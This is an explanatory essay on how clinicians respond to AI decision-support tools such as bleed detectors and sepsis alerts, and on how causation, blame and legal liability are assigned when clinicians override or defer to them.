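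Radiologists say they hardly trust AI when it contradicts them. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* (Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian, 2026) surveyed 65 radiologists who read head scans remotely with the help of a bleed detector. Half (50.8%) trusted the tool when it agreed with their reading, but only two (3.1%) trusted it when it conflicted with their first impression. Just 18.5% thought false alarms were rare enough to be acceptable.

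This distrust may be well founded, since a disputed flag from a decent tool can be wrong nine times in ten, as the worked example showed. But other answers from the same radiologists suggest they may not simply ignore the tool. Of those surveyed, 30.8% said frequent false alarms made them second-guess their own decisions, and 32.3% felt legally vulnerable if they overrode a recommendation. One wrote that the tool "could potentially 'frame' me".

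In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, which are weak, bulging spots in an artery, on 20 brain scans. Each radiologist read every scan once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. On half the scans, the AI flagged an aneurysm that wasn't there. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm at the falsely flagged spots in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only seven of 30 with it. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings either way.

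The tool also helped the inexperienced readers, who found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it. Their willingness to believe its flags produced both this improvement and the extra false alarms.

The survey and the experiment may be compatible. The survey asked about AI that conflicts with a radiologist's first impression, which assumes the radiologist has already formed one. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the AI's marks before reading the scan, and a reader who starts from the marks may never form an independent view for the AI to contradict. People who sincerely report distrusting the software could therefore still show strong automation bias. Experience also matters, but with only three readers in each group, Kim and colleagues could not measure its effect precisely.

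A radiologist can also act on a flag without believing it. Two of Kim and colleagues' readers said they would feel compelled to follow up AI findings for legal reasons, even if they doubted there was an aneurysm. Some of Mastrianni and colleagues' participants worried about the legal consequences of ignoring a recommendation, and a surgical trainee expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in a real emergency. Such a decision may be a response to how the clinician expects others to assign blame, although it would look like misplaced trust from the record alone.

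### Alerts that change nothing

In Copenhagen, software monitored calls to the emergency number and alerted the dispatcher when the conversation suggested a cardiac arrest. In *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021) randomly showed or hid the alert. They analysed 654 calls in which the software flagged an arrest and the patient really had one. Dispatchers recognised 93.1% of the arrests with the alert and 90.5% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. They recognised an arrest on average 20 seconds after a visible alert and 22 seconds after a hidden one, so the alert barely affected their speed.

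Dispatchers would have recognised another 22 arrests if they had heeded every alert they saw, but about 82% of the alerts were false. In the published counts for both groups, dispatchers missed 54 arrests that the software had detected, and they sent less than a full cardiac arrest response to 1,519 of its false alerts. These counts suggest that the software was right in roughly 3.4% of its disagreements with dispatchers, including those where the alert was hidden from them. Dispatchers who learned from experience would therefore ignore the software whenever they disagreed with it.

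That could still be a bad lesson. Heeding every alert would have meant about 28 extra full responses for each additional arrest recognised, and Blomberg and colleagues calculate that it would have raised urgent ambulance dispatches by 2.7%. By the reasoning behind the action threshold, the dispatchers should have heeded the alerts if missing an arrest is more than 28 times as bad as sending an ambulance unnecessarily. Many people would say it is, unless ambulances are so scarce that another patient would have to wait.

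*What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* reports that the Copenhagen software gave no reasons for its alerts. Reasons might have helped, but the experiments with nurses and intensive care physicians give little reason to expect so. Few other studies address this question. The systematic review *Artificial intelligence in cardiopulmonary resuscitation* found only three studies on recognising an arrest and activating the emergency response.

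Hospital staff ignore many sepsis alerts too. In *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, Mirugwe (2026) reports that staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. Alarm fatigue, the tendency to stop responding after too many false alarms, is an obvious explanation. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* summarises an evaluation of a widely used sepsis model across 38,455 hospital stays, in which 12% of the model's positive results were correct, or about seven false alarms for every true one. The Epic model also often repeated what staff already suspected. It reportedly identified 87% of high-risk patients overall, but only 53% when researchers used data from before staff ordered a blood culture, a standard test for infection in the blood.

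Clinicians respond to some alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* describes a Thai trial in which 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour when an AI system issued alerts, compared with about 60% under usual care. Nurses and intensive care doctors helped design another system, TREWS. Patients whose clinicians confirmed a TREWS alert within three hours were 18.7% less likely to die than patients whose alerts went unconfirmed for longer.

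The prompt responses were not randomly assigned, however. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* points out that staff probably respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or the shift is well staffed. Good staffing would make the alerts look more useful than they are, while having more very sick patients in the prompt-response group would make them look less useful. The 18.7% therefore doesn't measure how many deaths resulted from ignoring an alert.

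An alert may be easier to accept when it supports something a colleague has already noticed. *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*, from Columbia University Irving Medical Center, explains that a warning system called CONCERN calculates its risk score partly from how often nurses check on a patient, because they tend to watch more closely when something seems wrong. A doctor who dismisses a high score is therefore also disagreeing with the nurse. The American Medical Informatics Association reports that CONCERN reduced the risk of death by 35.6% in a study at two health systems.

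### Mistakes that start before the shift

Suppose a nurse misses an emergency after the software predicts a low risk. If the same prediction would have misled most competent nurses, the nurse was wrong, but it is hard to call the decision unreasonable. The hospital's conduct is harder to defend, because it had months before installing the software to find out how its nurses respond to wrong predictions.

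Experiments can suggest how much a tool contributes to a mistake. When Kim and colleagues' inexperienced readers assessed spots that the AI had falsely flagged, they recommended follow-up in 10 of 30 readings without AI and in 22 of 30 with it. These figures suggest that more than half of the unnecessary recommendations made with AI would not have happened without the false flag. Whoever chose to show the marks before the scan and to give the tool to trainees contributed to those recommendations.

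Some evidence suggests that training and experience help clinicians resist bad AI advice. Kim and colleagues' most experienced readers were not swayed by the false flags, Rosbach and colleagues found that experience reduced reliance on the AI, and the intensive care physicians stopped most of the dangerous doses. But Morey and colleagues say that neither years of experience nor familiarity with AI reliably predicts who will recover from its mistakes.

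Even if experience helps, hospitals decide which clinicians work at night and whom they can ask for advice. In Festor and colleagues' experiment, junior physicians wanted a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior physicians in 28%. If those requests count as escalations, juniors stopped or escalated 94% of the unsafe recommendations and seniors 91%, so juniors were about as safe as seniors when they could ask for help. A junior doctor with nobody to ask is more likely to let a dangerous recommendation through, and in that case the hospital's staffing is part of the cause.

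The larger difficulty is that resistance helps only when the advice is wrong. The Copenhagen dispatchers resisted the software and missed cardiac arrests that it had detected. Professionals need to be able to distinguish good advice from bad, and Morey and colleagues concluded that the nurses they studied could not do this reliably. Telling staff to be more sceptical would probably lead them to follow bad advice less often but reject good advice more often.

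Clinicians can be at fault for a mistake even when conditions outside their control contributed to it. Repeated false alarms help explain why a radiologist dismisses an AI flag without looking, and the hospital may share the fault, but skipping a check that takes seconds is still unreasonable.

The Copenhagen dispatchers had a harder choice because their instructions let them either ignore an alert or send an ambulance and a doctor immediately. Each dispatcher therefore had to decide, during a call lasting a few minutes, how many unnecessary ambulances were acceptable to avoid missing one cardiac arrest. The emergency service could have decided this in advance and told dispatchers when to follow the software.

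## Would the other decision have prevented the harm?

When a Copenhagen dispatcher ignored a correct alert, the mistake may have made no difference, because many people in cardiac arrest die no matter how quickly help comes. To find out whether a decision contributed to a harm, a reviewer needs to know what would have happened to the same patient under the other decision (the counterfactual).

### What the record leaves out

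No medical record shows how the stroke patient would have done if the decision about the drug had gone the other way. A reviewer can look at similar patients who had the other treatment, but their outcomes give only a probability that it would have prevented the harm.

Treatment prompted by an alert can also make the alert look less accurate than it is. Suppose a deterioration alert goes off for 100 patients, 40 of whom would collapse without treatment. Staff treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the collapses. The record then shows only 10 collapses, so the alert appears to have a false discovery rate of 90%, when the true rate is 60%. More effective treatment makes the alert look worse, so a nurse who relies on the record may wrongly learn to ignore the alert.

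*When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes one remedy, a hold-out group of patients who get standard care whatever the software predicts. The Copenhagen researchers did something similar when they hid alerts at random. But hold-out groups are hard to arrange in hospitals, and staff who believe in an alert will not want to withhold it from anyone. *Actions Have Consequences* (2026) proposes a test of whether predictions are changing the outcomes used to judge them. A hospital would have to repeat this test over time. Both methods apply to groups of patients, so a reviewer can't use either to determine whether a particular patient would have collapsed without treatment.

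### When the patient bleeds

If the radiologist overrides the flag, the team gives the drug, and the patient has a severe bleed, the outcome is evidence about who read the scan correctly. The strength of that evidence depends on how much more often the drug leads to severe bleeding in patients who already had a bleed than in patients who did not.

Suppose severe bleeding follows the drug in 60% of patients who already had a bleed and in 4% of those who did not (both figures are invented). In the earlier example, only the tool flagged the scans of 977 patients, 95 of whom had a bleed. If all 977 received the drug, 57 of those 95 would bleed severely, and so would about 35 of the other 882. The patient in question is one of these 92. Since 57 of them had a bleed on the scan, the chance that the tool was right rises from 9.7% to about 62%.

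That is a big change, but the radiologist was still right in 38% of these cases. The result also depends heavily on the 60% figure. The bleeds that radiologists miss tend to be small, so perhaps only 30% of these patients would bleed severely. The chance that the tool was right would then fall to 45%, so it would be more likely than not that the radiologist read the scan correctly, even though the patient bled.

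A good outcome also changes the estimate. If the patient does not bleed severely, the chance that there was a bleed on the scan falls from 9.7% to 4.3%. That is still above zero, so some of the radiologist's apparent successes are missed bleeds that happened to do no harm.

Using the outcome this way is not outcome bias, as long as the reviewer uses it only to judge whether the radiologist's answer was wrong. Anything an expert panel finds on rereading the scan can also inform that judgment.

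### Did the drug cause the bleeding?

Even if the radiologist missed a bleed, the patient might have bled severely without the drug. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined the *probability of necessity* in 1999 as the chance that the harm would not have happened without the treatment, given that the patient had the treatment and suffered the harm. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, show that under certain assumptions it equals

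1 − (risk of harm without the treatment ÷ risk of harm with it)

Suppose that without the drug, 30% of patients with a bleed and 0.5% of patients without one would bleed severely. The probability of necessity is then 1 − 30/60, or 50%, for a patient with a bleed and 1 − 0.5/4, or 87.5%, for a patient without one. Combining these with the 62% and 38% gives four possible explanations for what happened.

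| Was there a bleed on the scan? | Did the drug cause the severe bleeding? | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, and the radiologist missed it | Yes | 31% |
| Yes, and the radiologist missed it | No, it would have happened anyway | 31% |
| No | Yes, as a known risk of correct treatment | 33% |
| No | No, it would have happened anyway | 5% |

The drug caused the severe bleeding in 64% of these cases, so a relative who says "the AI told them not to treat, and if they had listened this wouldn't have happened" is probably right. But in just over half of that 64%, the scan was clean and the radiologist had read it correctly. The chance that a missed bleed led to the harm through the drug is therefore only 31%.

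The answer also depends on what the other decision is. Suppose the complaint is that the radiologist should have called a second reader. If that reader were as accurate as the one in the earlier example, the call would have prevented the severe bleeding in about 28% of cases. Failing to call may well have been the least reasonable thing anyone did that night, but it probably made no difference to this patient.

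### Two assumptions

The formula assumes no confounding, meaning that the treated and untreated patients used to estimate the two risks do not differ in other ways that affect the harm. It also assumes "no prevention", meaning that the treatment never protects anyone from the harm it causes in others. The second assumption is reasonable for severe bleeding, since a clot-dissolving drug will rarely prevent a bleed.

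Confounding can distort the result more than one might expect. Tian and Pearl use the example of an invented lawsuit in which Mr. A chose to take a drug and died. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 people given the drug died, compared with 14 of every 1,000 not given it, so the formula gives a 12.5% chance that the drug killed Mr. A. Outside the trial, 2 of the 1,000 people who chose the drug died, compared with 28 of the 1,000 who avoided it.

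Based on the trial, 28 of these 2,000 people would have died if none had taken the drug. The 28 people who avoided it and died account for all of those deaths. So nobody who chose the drug would have died without it, and it must have killed Mr. A. The probability that it did is 100% rather than 12.5%, because people who were already dying had stayed away from the drug.

Tian and Pearl made up these numbers to illustrate the point. Still, patients with disputed flags are not a random sample of stroke patients, and a reviewer who takes both risks from a trial assumes that this difference does not matter.

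### When the patient goes without the drug

Suppose the team follows the tool and withholds the drug, and the patient survives with a disability. A later MRI shows there was never a bleed. Everyone agrees that the tool was wrong and that the team was wrong to defer to it.

Suppose 75 out of 100 such patients end up disabled without the drug, and 65 with it. The drug would have spared 10 of the 75, so the probability that withholding it caused an untreated patient's disability is 10/75, or about 13%. These figures are invented too, but they are realistic. For treatment within three hours, the recovery rates in the trials that Emberson and colleagues pooled also give 13%.

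Mistaken deference is much harder to prove as a cause of harm here than mistaken override. If the radiologist overrode the tool and is known to have missed a bleed, and the patient then bled severely, there is a 50% chance that the drug was responsible. If the radiologist deferred to a known false alarm and the patient ended up disabled, there is a 13% chance that withholding the drug was responsible. The chances differ because the drug is very dangerous for a few patients and modestly helpful for many.

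This does not mean that mistaken deference does less harm. If the team withheld the drug from all 882 patients with a disputed flag and no bleed, about 660 would end up disabled, 88 more than if all 882 had received it. Nobody could say which patients the drug would have helped. A hospital that cared only about provable harm would therefore have a reason to withhold the drug too often.

The 13% also needs a correction because it assumes "no prevention", meaning that withholding the drug never saves anyone from death or disability. That is false in this case, since the drug causes some fatal bleeds. Without that assumption, 13% is only the lowest possible value. Tian and Pearl's bounds put the highest at 47%, because 35 of every 100 patients do well with the drug, and at most all 35 could come from the 75 who would otherwise be disabled.

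The probability could reach 47%, though, only if the drug ruined the recovery of every patient who would have done well without it. In Emberson and colleagues' trials, the drug caused about 2.3 extra deaths from brain bleeds within a week for every 100 patients. If all of those people would otherwise have recovered, the drug must have prevented a poor outcome in 12.3 patients per 100 to produce a net gain of 10, and the probability would be 16%. Bleeds that disable without killing would raise it a little.

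### Lost chances in court

In an ordinary negligence claim in the United States, the patient has to show both that someone was careless and that the carelessness more likely than not caused the harm. Tian and Pearl report that courts have often required the risk to more than double, which under their assumptions amounts to a probability of necessity above 50%. At a probability of 13%, no patient who wrongly went without the drug would receive compensation, however badly the hospital behaved.

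Some courts avoid this result by treating the *lost chance* of a better outcome as itself an injury. The patient then has to show that carelessness probably took away the chance, and the size of the chance affects only how much money the patient receives. In the Oregon Supreme Court's *Smith v. Providence Health & Services* (2017), a 49-year-old man came to an emergency room less than two hours after his speech slurred and his vision worsened. A CT scan showed no bleeding, so he was a candidate for the clot-dissolving drug. According to his complaint, the doctor blamed a sleep aid and sent him home, and did much the same the next night. By the time he had an MRI, a stroke had caused permanent brain damage.

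He claimed to have lost the chance to have a treatment that gives a much better outcome 33% of the time. The lower courts dismissed the case because 33% is less than half. The Oregon Supreme Court reversed and allowed the claim to go ahead, without deciding whether the doctors had been negligent.

In *Parkes v. Hermann* (2020), the Supreme Court of North Carolina reached the opposite result on similar facts. An emergency doctor failed to recognise a woman's stroke in time to give her the same drug. The court held that she could not recover damages for a lost chance and that any change to that rule was for the legislature. It quoted a 1937 decision that "the rights of the parties cannot be determined upon chance." Justice Earls, dissenting, replied that allowing the woman's claim would keep the usual standard of proof and apply it to a different injury.

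By 2014, courts in 41 states had considered the lost-chance doctrine, and 24 states had accepted some version of it. A few of those 24, such as Kansas and Oklahoma, relax the standard of causation instead of redefining the injury. Connecticut and Tennessee are among the states that reject the doctrine. In May 2024, the American Law Institute, a private body that publishes summaries of US law, approved a new restatement of malpractice law, and its table of contents includes a section on lost chance.

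Both stroke cases show how easily a court can misjudge the chance that treatment would have helped. In North Carolina, the evidence was that 20% to 26% of patients have a good outcome without the drug and up to 39% with it. The Court of Appeals described this as a 40% chance that treatment would have improved the woman's condition. But most of those 39% would have done well anyway, and the drug adds only 13 percentage points. The error didn't affect the result, since every figure was below 50%. In a state that allows damages for a lost chance, it could have tripled the award.

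The Oregon figure of 33% may have the same flaw, because it is almost exactly the share of early-treated patients who did well in Emberson and colleagues' trials. If it came from those trials, the man lost only the 10 or so percentage points that the drug added.

In *Oregon supreme court case could alter legal definition of injury*, a news article for the American Medical Association, Parks warned that lost-chance claims would allow speculation. That worry is stronger for rare conditions than for this drug, whose average effect researchers have measured in thousands of patients. With this drug, the speculation is mainly in applying that average to one person.

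### Subtraction or division

Courts that accept lost-chance claims also have to decide how much to award. In *Lost Chance of a Better Medical Outcome*, Simons (2023) gives the example of a patient who dies after a late cancer diagnosis raised the risk of death from 30% to 45%. Most courts subtract 30 from 45 and award 15% of full damages. Simons would divide that 15 by 45 and award a third. He argues that the 55% chance of surviving no longer matters because the patient is known to have died. Tian and Pearl's formula gives the same ratio.

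For the stroke patient who should have been given the drug but wasn't, subtraction gives 10% and the ratio gives about 13%. If full damages are $1 million, the award is $100,000 by subtraction and about $133,000 by the ratio.

The ratio gives total awards that match the harm caused. Withholding the drug from 100 patients causes 10 disabilities, or $10 million of harm. All 75 patients who end up disabled can sue, because nobody can tell which 10 the drug would have spared. Under the ratio, the hospital pays each of them $133,333, or $10 million in total. Under subtraction, it pays each $100,000, or $7.5 million in total. Subtraction would reach $10 million only if the 25 patients who recovered could also sue for the chance they lost, which hardly anyone supports. Simons takes this as a reason to treat lost chance as a special rule about causation, with the disability itself as the injury.

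### Dividing an outcome between a clinician and an AI system

The calculations so far compare two versions of a single decision. In intensive care, a clinician and an AI system may take turns making decisions for days, each responding to what the other did. Several researchers have tried to work out how much each one's decisions contributed to the outcome.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, consider an AI system that decides alone when its confidence is high and otherwise refers the case to a human. They call an error avoidable if the human working alone would not have made it, and inevitable otherwise. They tried this on chest X-rays, with a weak neural network as the AI and a stronger one as the doctor. The pair made 73 avoidable errors and 85 inevitable ones. The weak network had referred only 2 of the 85 inevitable errors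 to the stronger one.

Qi and colleagues hold the human responsible for those 2 errors. They assign the 73 avoidable errors and the other 83 inevitable ones to the AI and the people who designed its rule for asking for help, even though asking would not have prevented any of the 83. Assigning those 83 this way is a judgement about fault, based on the view that a system should ask when it might be wrong. A reviewer cannot use it to determine what caused an error. The method also does not cover a series of decisions.

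*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2023) examines a series of decisions. Its main test uses a simulator of sepsis treatment. In each round, an AI system recommends one of eight treatments, and a simulated clinician either accepts it or substitutes another. Treatment succeeds if the patient survives 20 rounds or goes home earlier.

They point out that a different recommendation from the AI might have saved the patient only because it would have prompted the clinician to do something else. To measure this, they compare what happened with two imagined scenarios. In the first, the AI makes the other recommendation and everything follows from that. In the second, the AI does what it really did, but the clinician acts as they would have if the recommendation had changed. Any improvement in the second scenario must be due to the clinician's different actions. Even when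 the clinician usually trusted the AI, this effect was large for close to 40% of the AI actions whose replacement would probably have saved the patient.

### One case, step by step

*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends the method and applies it to one simulated patient whose treatment failed. At step 10, the clinician accepted the AI's advice to use a ventilator. The alternative was a drug that raises blood pressure.

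1. Build a model with equations for the patient's next condition, the AI's next recommendation and the clinician's next response. Each equation includes a random term for luck, meaning everything the model can't otherwise explain.
2. Find the values of luck that fit what really happened to this patient. The researchers drew 100 sets of them.
3. Change the clinician's choice at step 10 to the blood-pressure drug, keep the luck the same, and run the case again. Treatment now succeeds 82% of the time.
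4. Go back to the ventilator at step 10, but have the clinician and the AI behave afterwards as they did in the reruns with the drug. Treatment succeeds about 37% of the time. So 37 of the 82 percentage points came from better decisions later on, and the other 45 came from what the drug did to the patient's condition.
5. Divide the 37 points between the clinician and the AI.

The last step is difficult because the effects of the AI's and the clinician's decisions depend on each other. Suppose that changing only the AI's later decisions would raise the success rate from 0% to 20%, and changing only the clinician's would raise it to 10%. Changing both would raise it to 37%, which is 7 points more than the sum of the separate gains. The researchers divide the total using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each party's changes add when they are made first and when they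 are made second. The AI's changes would add 20 points if made first and 27 if made second, so its share is 23.5 points. The clinician's would add 10 or 17, for a share of 13.5.

In the simulated case, the researchers suggest that the clinician should bear 73.5% of the blame for the choice at step 10. They leave out the 26.5% of the effect that came through the AI's later decisions because, they argue, a clinician should foresee how a treatment affects the patient but may not be able to foresee how an unfamiliar AI system will respond. A clinician who knew the system well might bear all of the blame, so the percentage depends on an opinion about what the clinician should have known.

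The analysis also did not measure the effect of the AI's advice at step 10, which was to use the ventilator, because it changed only the clinician's choice. To measure that, a reviewer would have to change the AI's recommendation instead and repeat the analysis.

As the simulated clinician trusted the AI more, the clinician's share of the effect from later decisions shrank, reaching zero for a clinician who never overrode the AI. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) similarly found that a person working with a far more capable system has little causal responsibility, even when the person formally has a major role. This makes sense as a description of who influenced the outcome, but it would be an absurd measure of fault, because a clinician could escape blame by approving everything without reading it.

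### What hospitals would need

The researchers could rerun the sepsis case because they had the simulator. To do the same, a hospital would need a record of the patient's condition at every step, a model of how such patients respond to each treatment, and a copy of the AI software as it was that night. It would also need to know what the clinician would have done in situations that never arose. This is harder to predict for a real clinician, who gets tired and may change their mind about the software after a few false alarms, than for the simulated one, who overrides the AI with a fixed probability.

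Better records would not be enough, because different models can fit all the same data and still give different answers about what would have happened. For example, the 13% and the 47% for the patient who went without the drug are both consistent with 75% of patients being disabled without the drug and 65% with it.

To get a single answer, Triantafyllou and colleagues assume that the possible outcomes have an order, and that more luck never moves a patient down that order, whatever the treatment. This rules out cases where one of two similar patients would do better on the ventilator and the other on the drug, and such cases are surely common. In a simpler simulation where they knew the true answers, deliberately using a wrong order could produce large errors. They acknowledge that assumptions like these often fail in practice, and suggest calculating a range instead. *Bounding Probabilities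 of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how partial knowledge of what causes what can narrow such a range. In the stroke case, knowing roughly how many patients the drug kills was enough to make 47% implausible.

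## What does the law require of clinicians, hospitals and manufacturers?

In a negligence claim, a patient has to prove that somebody fell below the standard of care, as well as that the other decision would have prevented the harm. The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonably competent practitioner in the circumstances. The legal scholar Amelie Berz explains in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* that doctors are liable for failing to make a reasonable choice, and that a wrong choice is not negligent in itself.

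Lawyers can still largely only guess how courts will apply the law when a clinician and an AI system disagree. Berz cites more than 30 court decisions, and none concerns a clinician who overrode an AI system or deferred to one. Lawyers have to reason from older cases about other medical decisions.

### The Bolam and Bolitho tests

The English test for clinical negligence comes from *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957). A patient had electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug or anyone restraining him, and the convulsions injured him badly. Doctors at the time disagreed about those precautions. The hospital was not negligent, because its staff had followed a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepted as proper.

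*Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997) made clear that expert opinion supporting a clinician must also have a logical basis. A child died after hospital staff failed to put a breathing tube in his windpipe, and the court accepted expert evidence that a reasonable doctor might not have done so. But Lord Browne-Wilkinson said that experts who defend a risky practice must have weighed its risks against its benefits.

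Under these tests, two doctors can make opposite choices and both be blameless. Dr. Parker could monitor the patient with the small lung clot, and a colleague could give the full dose of blood thinner, as long as responsible doctors support each choice for logical reasons.

The stroke team has less legal leeway because it can often check before acting. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as an example of a court examining why a doctor did not use available diagnostic technology. The court found the failure to refer the patient indefensible even though serious harm was unlikely. A stroke team could face the same criticism if it gives a clot-dissolving drug despite a disputed flag without asking anyone else to look at the scan.

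### Must a doctor follow the more accurate system?

Berz accepts that AI systems outperform many doctors on average, and cites a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85% of the doctors. But Berz argues that this gives doctors no duty to follow an AI system. A court judges one decision about one patient, and a system that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor in question. The doctor also rarely knows how often the system errs with similar patients. And if every doctor followed the system, overall accuracy might rise while patients from groups scarce in the training data did worse.

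The first of these reasons is weaker than it looks. As Berz also explains, English law measures doctors against an ordinary competent colleague, whatever their own ability, though it takes account of any special knowledge they have. An unusually good radiologist can therefore argue that the tool's average performance is irrelevant, but a radiologist of ordinary skill can't if the tool is better than ordinary radiologists at reading that kind of scan.

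Berz would recognise a duty to follow an AI system only under certain conditions:

1. Using the system must be lawful and appropriate. It needs regulatory approval, and the patient must be of a kind it was designed for.
2. A body with authority must have endorsed it. In England this could be the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which published guidance on AI software for stroke in 2024. General acceptance by the profession could eventually do the same job.
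3. The clinician must be able to understand, in clinical terms, why the system produced its output. For a scan, a map of the areas that influenced the result might be enough.

Even then, a doctor could reject the output and explain why. A known weakness of the tool would be a good explanation, but Berz would not accept unease alone as a reason for not using an endorsed tool.

The third condition is the most debatable. In the experiments with nurses and intensive care doctors, explanations did little to help people spot bad advice. If a thoroughly tested system were right far more often than doctors but could not explain itself, this condition would let a doctor ignore it, and patients would be worse off. The condition is less of a problem for a bleed detector that marks the suspicious spot, because the radiologist can look there.

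Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau argue in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019) that once machine diagnosis is demonstrably better than human diagnosis, existing malpractice law will make it the standard of care. They fear that machines alone will end up making diagnoses, and want to change the rules so that physicians keep a meaningful part in the process.

Both predictions could come true, because a duty to use a tool is different from a duty to accept its output. A hospital might one day be negligent for reading stroke scans without a detector, while radiologists who have one remain free to reject a flag for good reasons.

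### The stroke case in each direction

Suppose the tool flags a bleed, the radiologist sees none, the team gives the drug and the patient bleeds. The earlier calculation showed that giving the drug and withholding it can be about equally good here, so a responsible body of doctors could support either. The patient's lawyer would have a stronger argument that someone should have called a second reader.

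Under a formula from a 1947 US judgment by Judge Learned Hand, failing to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it is less than the probability of the harm multiplied by its size. Berz notes that English courts weigh the same factors without the arithmetic, although the formula is not part of English law.

If the drug's average benefit to a patient without a bleed is *B*, and its harm to a patient with one is nine times as large, a second reading avoids about 0.8*B* of harm per disputed flag. It also causes about 0.06*B* of harm, through a ten-minute wait and the few patients from whom the reader would wrongly withhold the drug. Even if the second reader missed a third of the bleeds that the first had missed, the second reading would avoid about nine times as much harm as it caused.

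Suppose instead that the team defers to the flag, withholds the drug, and the patient is left disabled by a clot. Berz thinks that relying on an endorsed system is reasonable at first sight, but that a doctor may be liable for not testing an output that other evidence contradicts. If the mark sits on an ordinary vein, the team should not accept it without question. (The claim would probably still fail on causation, as the 13% figure showed.)

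The radiologist may instead report a bleed when the tool finds none. In the earlier example, the chance of a bleed in that case was 21.7%. Withholding the drug would be much easier to defend than giving it. A team that trusted the tool and gave the drug could defend its decision only if the harm of treating a patient with a bleed were less than about 3.6 times the benefit of treating a patient without one.

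A duty to follow the more accurate reader would lead to wrong decisions in this second kind of conflict. Take the earlier example of a tool that was more accurate than the radiologist. When only the tool reports a bleed, the chance of one is 35%, which is above the 10% threshold, so the team should withhold the drug even though the flag is probably false. When only the radiologist reports a bleed, the chance is 14.5%, so the team should still withhold the drug, even though the tool is right in about six of seven such cases. If the standard of care required following the more accurate tool, teams would give the drug to patients flagged only by the radiologist and be legally safe in doing so.

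### Allowances for emergencies

English judges take account of the conditions in which a doctor was working. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1986), a junior doctor put a catheter into a premature baby's vein instead of an artery, which made the baby's oxygen readings misleading. The junior asked a more senior doctor to check, but the senior doctor missed the mistake. The Court of Appeal held that the senior doctor was negligent but the junior was not, because the junior had asked for help. The House of Lords later overturned the result because of how the lower courts had handled causation.

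Lord Justice Mustill also said in *Wilsher* that courts should make full allowance for "battle conditions". If an emergency forces someone to do too many things at once, a court should not readily treat one mistake as negligence. But the court refused to lower the standard for inexperience. A trainee reading a head scan at night still has to meet the standard of the post, and the safest way to do that is to call a senior colleague.

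Some US states go much further in protecting emergency clinicians. In Texas, a patient suing over care in an emergency department generally has to prove wilful and wanton negligence. Georgia requires clear and convincing evidence of gross negligence. Forgetting to call a second reader would probably not meet either standard.

An allowance for emergencies excuses only errors that the emergency made harder to avoid. A radiologist with six urgent scans waiting has a better excuse for a hasty reading than one with a single scan. A hospital that hasn't decided who settles a disputed AI flag has a weaker excuse than either, because it had months to decide. Berz suggests that emergency care protocols could automatically send such conflicts to another human reviewer.

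### Juries and court-appointed experts

In the United States, each side in a malpractice case hires its own experts, and a lay jury usually decides which to believe. One expert might testify that the detector finds 95% of bleeds and that no careful doctor would ignore it. The other might reply that nine in ten of its disputed flags are false. Both figures are true of the tool in the earlier example, and a jury that heard only the first could easily think the radiologist had been reckless. (How jurors react to such evidence is a separate question, which researchers have tested in experiments.)

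German civil courts have no juries. The judge appoints an expert, normally a doctor in the same specialty, and relies mostly on that expert's opinion. A party can submit a report from its own expert, but the court treats it as part of that party's argument. This protects the radiologist from a hired expert with an extreme view, but it also makes the outcome depend heavily on one doctor's opinion of AI. Radiologists differ in their opinions of AI, since some reject almost none of a tool's flags and others reject about half.

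German courts also presume that the provider made an error if harm comes from a risk the provider could fully control, such as faulty equipment. A patient might try to apply this rule to a wrong AI output. The hospital would answer that nobody can fully control the errors of a detector that works as designed, which seems right for an isolated false flag. That answer would be less convincing if the hospital had skipped an update or fed the tool scans of the wrong type.

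### Liability sinks

A patient who sues in England will usually base the claim on the clinician's conduct, even if the software contributed more to the harm. *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence* (Lawton, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons. An employer has to pay for the negligence of its staff (vicarious liability), so the patient can prove a case against one doctor and collect from the hospital. A claim against a developer also needs more evidence and more expensive experts.

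Lawton and colleagues worry that clinicians will absorb liability the way a heat sink absorbs heat. They compare this to Tesla's Autopilot, which in many collisions handed back control less than a second before impact. The driver had no time to respond but would probably still be liable in a country with fault-based rules, such as the UK. A clinician may likewise have little influence over how an AI system was built or installed. Although the hospital pays, its liability depends on a finding that the clinician was at fault.

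The parallel is closest when a clinician must accept or reject a treatment recommendation without knowing what produced it. It is weaker for a bleed flag, since the radiologist can examine the same image and could read such images before the tool existed. Lawton and colleagues prefer systems that predict the effects of each treatment and leave the choice to the clinician and the patient. That role would be more familiar to clinicians, but in the sepsis experiment the less directive displays led to worse choices than a single recommendation did.

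### The hospital's own duties

A hospital also owes patients a duty of its own, so they can sue it for failures that no single employee committed, such as poor training on a new tool. A hospital could be negligent for choosing a detector without testing it, or for changing the alert setting without telling the radiologists, even if everyone on duty acted reasonably.

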